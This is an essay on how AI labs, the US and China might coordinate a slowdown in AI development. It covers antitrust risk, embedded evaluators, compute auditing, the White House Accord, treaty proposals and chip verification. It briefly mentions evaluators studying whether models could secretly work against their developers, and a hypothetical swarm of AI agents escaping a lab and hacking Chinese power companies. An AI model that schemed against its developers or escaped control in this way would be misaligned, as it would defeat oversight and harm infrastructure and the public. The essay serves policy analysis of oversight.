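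Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive because the law triples the damages. Suppose 20 million people pay $240 a year for AI subscriptions, and a court finds that a slowdown made each subscription worth 5% less. The damages would be $240 million, tripled to $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the labs. Anthropic takes in that much in about four days, but business customers could claim far more. Breaking the Sherman Act can also be a crime, and executives have gone to prison for fixing prices.

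### The first lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called on labs to slow down together, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies formed an illegal pact largely on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei. They also cite the July statement by lab employees as an early sign of coordination.

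The plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement, since competitors can legally reach the same decision independently. The public messages of September 12 are weak evidence, because none of the leaders said how much they would slow down or when. Subscribers would also have trouble showing that they had lost anything within six days. A signed pacing agreement would make a later lawsuit much stronger.

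The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Supreme Court has long allowed competitors to lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition.

### How a slowdown could serve as a cartel

A pacing agreement could make labs richer at their customers' expense. Two labs might each spend $6 billion a year on research, mostly because the other does. If both cut this to $2 billion, each saves $4 billion and neither loses customers to the other. Customers get worse models and have no better alternative. The labs save this money whether or not AI is dangerous, so they might want to keep the agreement after the danger has passed.

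A cap on total compute would suit a cartel better than a cap on the share of compute used for research, because limiting the total would make AI scarcer. Gan distinguishes rules about research and safety from agreements about prices or output, but adds that this distinction doesn't prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless. An agreement would be harder to abuse if it expired on a fixed date and someone other than the labs decided whether to renew it.

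AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Many state officials also seem wary. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass AI safety laws that don't shield the leading companies from competition. Their view matters because states can bring antitrust cases even when the federal government chooses not to.

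### The routes that remain

Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either, only a narrow one for safety, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room to work together on safety than the debate over an exemption suggests. But none of the existing routes would fully protect an agreement to slow down.

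A lab can lawfully slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is legally riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had used a call with investors to propose terms for ending a price war.

Labs can also write technical standards together, and courts generally judge this work by the rule of reason. A 1984 law, since expanded, gives similar protection to joint research ventures, but the law doesn't cover most agreements that restrict the research members do outside the venture. Labs could therefore probably agree on how to test a model or how to count research compute, but agreeing to use less research compute would be much riskier legally.

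A company unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department for a review letter. In a favorable letter, the department states that it doesn't currently intend to sue, but it can change its mind, and subscribers and states can still go to court. In September Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. The department and the FTC had already opened a public inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead hopes the guidance will clarify when a pause should be judged under the rule of reason. That would help labs' lawyers, but neither guidance nor a review letter binds courts.

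Legislation would solve most of the problem. If Congress required labs to stop at a certain level of capability, a lab that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. Amodei has since outlined a law that includes speed limits, so his plan now depends on Congress rather than on a private agreement.

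### Letting evaluators in

Embedded evaluators could keep labs from hiding their progress from rivals. In September Anthropic promised to let such evaluators in, and the next month it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work.

Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators need enough expertise to recognize misleading test results, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

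Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for assessing how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, a tiny team for examining a company that spends $1.7 billion a quarter on staff. Checking compliance with a speed limit all year would probably take many more people.

Altman also promised evaluators the same access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of that promise. OpenAI gives each evaluator only the access OpenAI thinks a particular assessment needs. One evaluator, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

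OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are reasonable for a study of a model's behavior, but they would seriously weaken checks on a speed limit, because an employee's account might be the first sign that a lab had broken the limit.

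OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so they wouldn't show whether the company was keeping to a limit. METR's work at Anthropic came closer to showing this because it examined data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI in research.

### What Anthropic held back

Evaluators may see evidence that the public can't. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in METR's report, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. METR also kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

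Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the information could speed up other developers, is plausible. Checking a slowdown would make little sense if every lab learned from the checks how to go faster. But the best evidence of how fast a lab is improving will often be what its competitors most want, so the public may usually not see it. Readers of METR's report can tell that information is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

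METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

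The public wording matched the central estimate but left out how uncertain it was. Such differences would matter more if a law or an agreement required a lab to slow down at two. The public would have more reason to trust the result if a second evaluator or a government agency could study the same evidence and publish its own estimate, without revealing the evidence to competitors.

### Counting compute

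Limits on compute are easier to check than limits on capability, because chips are physical objects and labs already track what runs on them. Dean and Larsen offer the most detailed plan, in which each lab logs and sorts the jobs its chips run and an outside auditor checks the published totals.

The log for a research job would include the chip type and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. The log for a customer's job would include the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the lab later trained on the result. The lab would keep a transcript only if the customer's contract allowed it.

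The lab would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI systems and people would identify which jobs improve capabilities.

Along with the totals, the lab would publish an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in that category really belonged to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%, though further samples would soon raise it. The descriptions would help only if readers could recognize capability research from them.

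Dean and Larsen want false reports to have legal consequences. They would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks California already requires, then move them to financial reports or a stricter regulation. They expect directors who could be liable for a false figure to check it themselves.

They don't think this basic system is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give labs a strong reason to misreport. With stronger auditing, they estimate that the error could be limited to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a lab's compute, Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff period gives a rough idea of its importance:

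| Research share a lab reports | True share | Delay if the report were accurate | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 21% | 7.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 5% | 11% | 15.1 months | 9.5 months |

An error of this size would shorten the delay by about two months under a 15% cap, so imperfect auditing would still preserve most of the benefit. Under a 5% cap, it would shorten the delay by more than five months. Gan's common rule requires research shares well under 1%, which would need much more precise checks.

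### The White House Accord

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their work with evaluators as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the accord on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which provide much of the labs' computing, did not sign.

Gan describes four layers of protection in the Accord. Each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. An internal team makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

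The Accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force. On December 3 the White House published these deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
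| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will check. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI.

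The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. The White House's support wouldn't protect them by itself. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and approval didn't excuse oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices. But standards for safety controls are much less likely to cause antitrust problems than limits on research. The Accord doesn't address speed, which probably makes it safer legally.

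Gan mainly objects to this omission. Each lab can still choose how much compute to put into capability research, and it gains as much as before from getting ahead. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change this incentive.

In Gan's model, labs would respond to added safety by going faster. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because the danger was lower, labs would raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance would fall only to 66%. Across several such cases, the faster pace offset between a quarter and a third of the improvement.

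A fall from 75% to 66% would still be a large benefit from a voluntary agreement. Gan accepts that audits can reduce risk. The model doesn't measure how well the Accord's own checks would work, so real audits could do better or worse than the example.

The Accord could also make a later speed limit easier to enforce. Auditors need time to learn how a lab works, and labs need time to build reliable records. If that work were done before Congress passed a law like the one Amodei wants, the law could take effect sooner. This depends on what the companies hire their auditors to examine, because an auditor who only tests whether a model refuses to help build weapons won't learn how the lab allocates its chips.

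## Whether the United States and China could slow together

An American law could bind OpenAI and Anthropic, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. How long the United States could slow down alone depends on how far ahead it is and on how fast Chinese labs would move without new American models to copy.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates put China four to eight months behind the United States. Every model that has led Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A study by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV, found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

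An American government agency also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models in the British study, and put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model did worse in the agency's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested, so public scores may make Chinese models look closer than they are.

American and Chinese models look very close on some public measures. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026)). CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* reports that in March the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The scores, 1,503 and 1,464, imply that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Neither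 comparison includes American labs' unreleased models.

The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted. Much of China's progress comes from training on American models' answers and using methods that Americans discovered. If the lead is six months, Chinese labs working without this help would move at about half the American pace. The time until they catch up is

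lead ÷ (Chinese pace − American pace)

where a pace of 1 is today's full American speed. For a six-month lead, this gives:

| American pace | China keeps up full American speed | China manages half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 6 months | 12 months |
| Quarter speed | 8 months | 24 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | China never catches up |

If China continues at full speed, the United States can delay AI by six months, however it uses its lead. If China manages only half speed, the United States can gain a year by halting or 18 months by slowing to quarter speed. The 18-month figure is optimistic because labs that kept releasing better models, even slowly, would still give China something to copy. Amodei's year or two is therefore near the limit of what the United States could achieve alone, and Lifland's many years are far beyond it.

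Racing might not protect the American lead. The AI Futures Project points out that American labs can't yet keep out a determined government's hackers, so China might steal a powerful model soon after an American lab built it.

### What Chinese leaders and scientists say

Chinese leaders have sounded more cautious about AI than Trump has. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work.

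Ding wanted AI to have brakes but was not calling for slower development. The Chinese government wants businesses and public services to adopt AI quickly. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress partly to this policy and partly to constraints on their industry. A country that mainly wants to spread AI through its economy would lose little from a cap on capability research, as long as it could keep using its chips to serve customers. But Chinese officials object to a few countries controlling AI, so they would probably reject a limit that kept China permanently behind the United States.

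Some prominent Chinese scientists go further than their government. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Their signatures don't commit the Chinese government to anything.

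### The incident channel

On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. China's State Council confirmed both, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

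An alert channel between the United States and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American lab and broke into Chinese power companies, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it wasn't a deliberate attack. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the mistrust and American accusations of AI theft.

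But the channel doesn't limit what either country may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972.

### Plan S: halt the largest training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted a treaty to prevent it. The AI Futures Project calls the draft Plan S. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set limits on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

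| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

A developer doing a training run in the middle range would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would work at the training site and could not take data away. The treaty's technical staff could allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

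These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum they allow. Kaplan gave 10²⁶ operations as a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which is 100 times the maximum allowed.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier for Anthropic's training runs, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But they could perform 10²² in 18 days, so a developer could still use a small hidden cluster to break the rule on reporting medium-sized runs.

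To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, data on power use, intelligence, and employee tips. Either country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but both would have to agree to it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a diplomatic problem because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites there even though Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

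The draft also bans research on better training methods. Without that ban, the limit on operations would soon stop working. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations will match what a run of 10²⁶ achieves today in a little over four years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about two and a half years. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The ban would still be the hardest part of the draft to enforce, since researchers can come up with ideas without using any chips.

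The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. If they disagreed about a change, the existing limits would generally stay in place. Countries outside the agreement couldn't buy AI chips. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then take stronger measures to disrupt the project. This could lead to a dangerous confrontation, especially if the country were China or the United States.

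The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and the world has a jointly monitored project to build it. They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such a treaty and that the United States would give up its lead under one. They would begin with smaller steps to build confidence, and the incident channel could be one.

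### Plan A: rise together under a shared ceiling

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development without stopping it, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, explains how the agreement would work.

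The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centers that each side's auditors could inspect. Companies would keep training and selling models there, below a capability ceiling that the countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. They would build superintelligence only when they were very confident of keeping it safe.

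*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that data centers used for frontier training would have to publish their methods, though those that serve customers could stay private. Publishing would let safety researchers everywhere examine the work and would make cheating easier to notice. It would also expose American labs' trade secrets.

| | Plan S | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Operations in a training run | How capable a model may be |
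| Chips | Groups above 16 H100s in monitored sites | Nearly all in jointly audited sites |
| Research on better methods | Banned | Allowed, but public |
| If the deal breaks down | Sanctions, then disruption | Each side can destroy the other's newer chips |
| When stronger AI may be built | After alignment is solved, perhaps in decades | Gradually, with superintelligence around 2040 |

Plan A would fit new chips with kill switches that the rival country controls. The threat to destroy the chips is meant to prevent a jump in capability if the deal collapses. A country that left would lose its new chips, so it would gain much less by leaving. But a false alarm or a hacker could trigger the switches and destroy trillions of dollars of equipment.

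Astral Codex Ten argues that a deal shouldn't slow AI development too much, because treaties break down over time. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal a little over two years after it took effect.

Hidden chips also limit how long a deal can last. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, such a project would work at about 12% of full speed, and an 18-month takeoff would take it about 12 years. Publishing research would shorten that time, since the secret project could use everyone's better methods. Plan A would therefore try to get most of its progress from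 larger training runs, which a project with few chips can't copy.

The same hidden chips would be a bigger problem under Plan S. If OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, then 1.5% of the total was around 200,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. A country that secretly used them this way while everyone else obeyed the limit would soon have the best AI in the world, whereas under Plan A it would be competing with legal projects many times larger.

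### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they also need to know what the chips are doing without reading customers' conversations or stealing trade secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable that enters or leaves a data center. The device computes a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector keeps only the hashes. If the inspector later asks for a piece of data, the owner can't substitute a harmless version, because its hash wouldn't match.

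The inspector would need to examine only a small sample of records. If a data center disguised one record in every thousand, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes random checks of this kind, done on computers with no outside connection, and says they could distinguish training from serving customers.

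A cruder method is to make large training runs impractical. According to *Article VII* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, chips exchange much more data with each other during training than when answering questions. Inspectors could therefore replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones and check that nobody had changed them back. This wouldn't require access to anyone's data, but a new training method that needed less communication between chips could defeat it.

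According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for Plan A will probably take one to two years to prepare. The AI Futures Project says that if governments made a deal before it was ready, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a while. Preparing now would make a later agreement much less disruptive, even if neither government has decided to sign one.

Good monitoring wouldn't be enough to keep a deal in force. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can show whether a country is obeying but can't give it a reason to keep obeying as its leaders and relative power change. The countries would still have to trust the inspectors and the first declarations of how many chips each had. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions. The two governments would need one because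 they would have to agree repeatedly on when to raise the ceiling. Plan S is clearer on this point because its limits stay in place when the governments disagree.

### Trading technology for restraint

A country that is behind in the race has less to lose from a catastrophe, because it probably wouldn't have won anyway. The leader can sometimes give it more to lose by sharing technology.

Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth 100. If either races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A country that races while the other holds back improves its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If the country behind has a 30% chance of winning when both hold back, holding back is worth 30 to it, but racing alone is worth 32 (80% of 40), so it races.

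If the leader shares enough technology to raise the other country's chance to 42%, holding back is worth 42 to the country behind and racing alone is worth 41.6, so it holds back. The leader gains too, because its own prospects are worth 58, compared with 56 (80% of 70) if both had raced without sharing.

The trade depends on the size of the gap:

| Chance of the country behind | Does it hold back without a deal? | Leader's value if it shares | Leader's value if both race | Result |
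|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Yes | – | 44 | Both hold back without sharing |
| 30% | No | 58 | 56 | The leader shares, and both hold back |
| 10% | No | 58 | 72 | Both race |

The leading country would have to give up too much for a joint slowdown if its lead were very large, and nothing if its lead were small. A lead of a few months might make a trade possible, but nobody knows how likely a country with that lead would be to win.

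Sharing is also risky because the leader can't take the technology back. If both countries later decided that the chance of catastrophe was only 15%, the country with a 42% chance would do better by racing, since 85% of 52 is 44.2, which is more than 42. The leader would then face a stronger rival. The leader could reduce this risk by sharing in stages, or by offering access to models on monitored computers instead of handing over the models.

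Plan A offers China a large trade of this kind. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would accept because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. An American government that expects to win might refuse, since a tie would be a worse result for it.

### The battleship treaty of 1922

Countries have agreed to slow an expensive race before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total weight of their battleships and battle cruisers:

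| Country | Limit on battleships and battle cruisers |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons |
| Britain | 525,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons |
| France | 175,000 tons |
| Italy | 175,000 tons |

They scrapped dozens of ships, including some that were still under construction, and with a few exceptions stopped building new ones for ten years.

The treaty saved a great deal of money. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in the 1921 budget year to about $333 million two years later, though some of that drop came from the end of the war. Japan had been spending about a third of its national budget on its navy, and its naval spending fell by roughly two fifths over the same period.

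Some of the competition moved to other types of ships. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so Britain, the United States and Japan built more than forty heavy cruisers, most of them close to the maximum size. It also let countries turn unfinished battleships and battle cruisers into aircraft carriers. Two of the Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor, Akagi and Kaga, were converted this way. A second treaty in 1930 limited the number of cruisers, but Japanese naval officers resented their country's smaller share. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended in 1936.

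The treaty had no inspectors, but it worked fairly well because battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreign diplomats can find. Japan did build some cruisers heavier than the rules allowed. Data centers are almost as hard to hide as shipyards, so counting chips is a little like counting ships. Software research is much harder to monitor, because a lab can copy a finished model onto a few disks, and a new method can let it do more with the chips it is allowed. A naval treaty would have been much harder to enforce if, each year, shipyards had needed only a sixth as much steel as the year before to build the same ship.

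Japan left the interwar naval treaties, which had limited it to a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States. A treaty that froze the American lead in AI would save both the United States and China money, but China might likewise leave once it thought it could do better alone.

### Do chip controls help or hurt?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the strategy as holding back China's supply of compute while increasing America's. Amodei hopes the controls will buy time for an American slowdown. They also leave fewer chips in China that inspectors would have to find under a future treaty.

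U.S. export controls on chips have not stopped China from staying close to the United States in AI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) finds that Chinese labs innovate near the frontier despite having much less compute, helped by sharing their models openly. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. American officials can't use Nvidia's sales records to trace chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories produce.

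Controls could make a deal harder in another way. If they cut China's chance of winning from 30% to 10% in the example above, China would have less to lose by racing and the United States would have less reason to share. The controls also add to mistrust. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an American effort to prevent misuse of AI in general turned into one aimed at China.

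Export controls would help an agreement most if the United States were willing to relax them. It could offer China more chips on the condition that they went to data centers with inspectors. China would gain computing power, and both countries would know where the chips were. Both treaty plans would similarly supply chips to countries that accept monitoring and withhold them from the rest. But China could expel the inspectors and keep the chips, unless the United States had a way to disable them.
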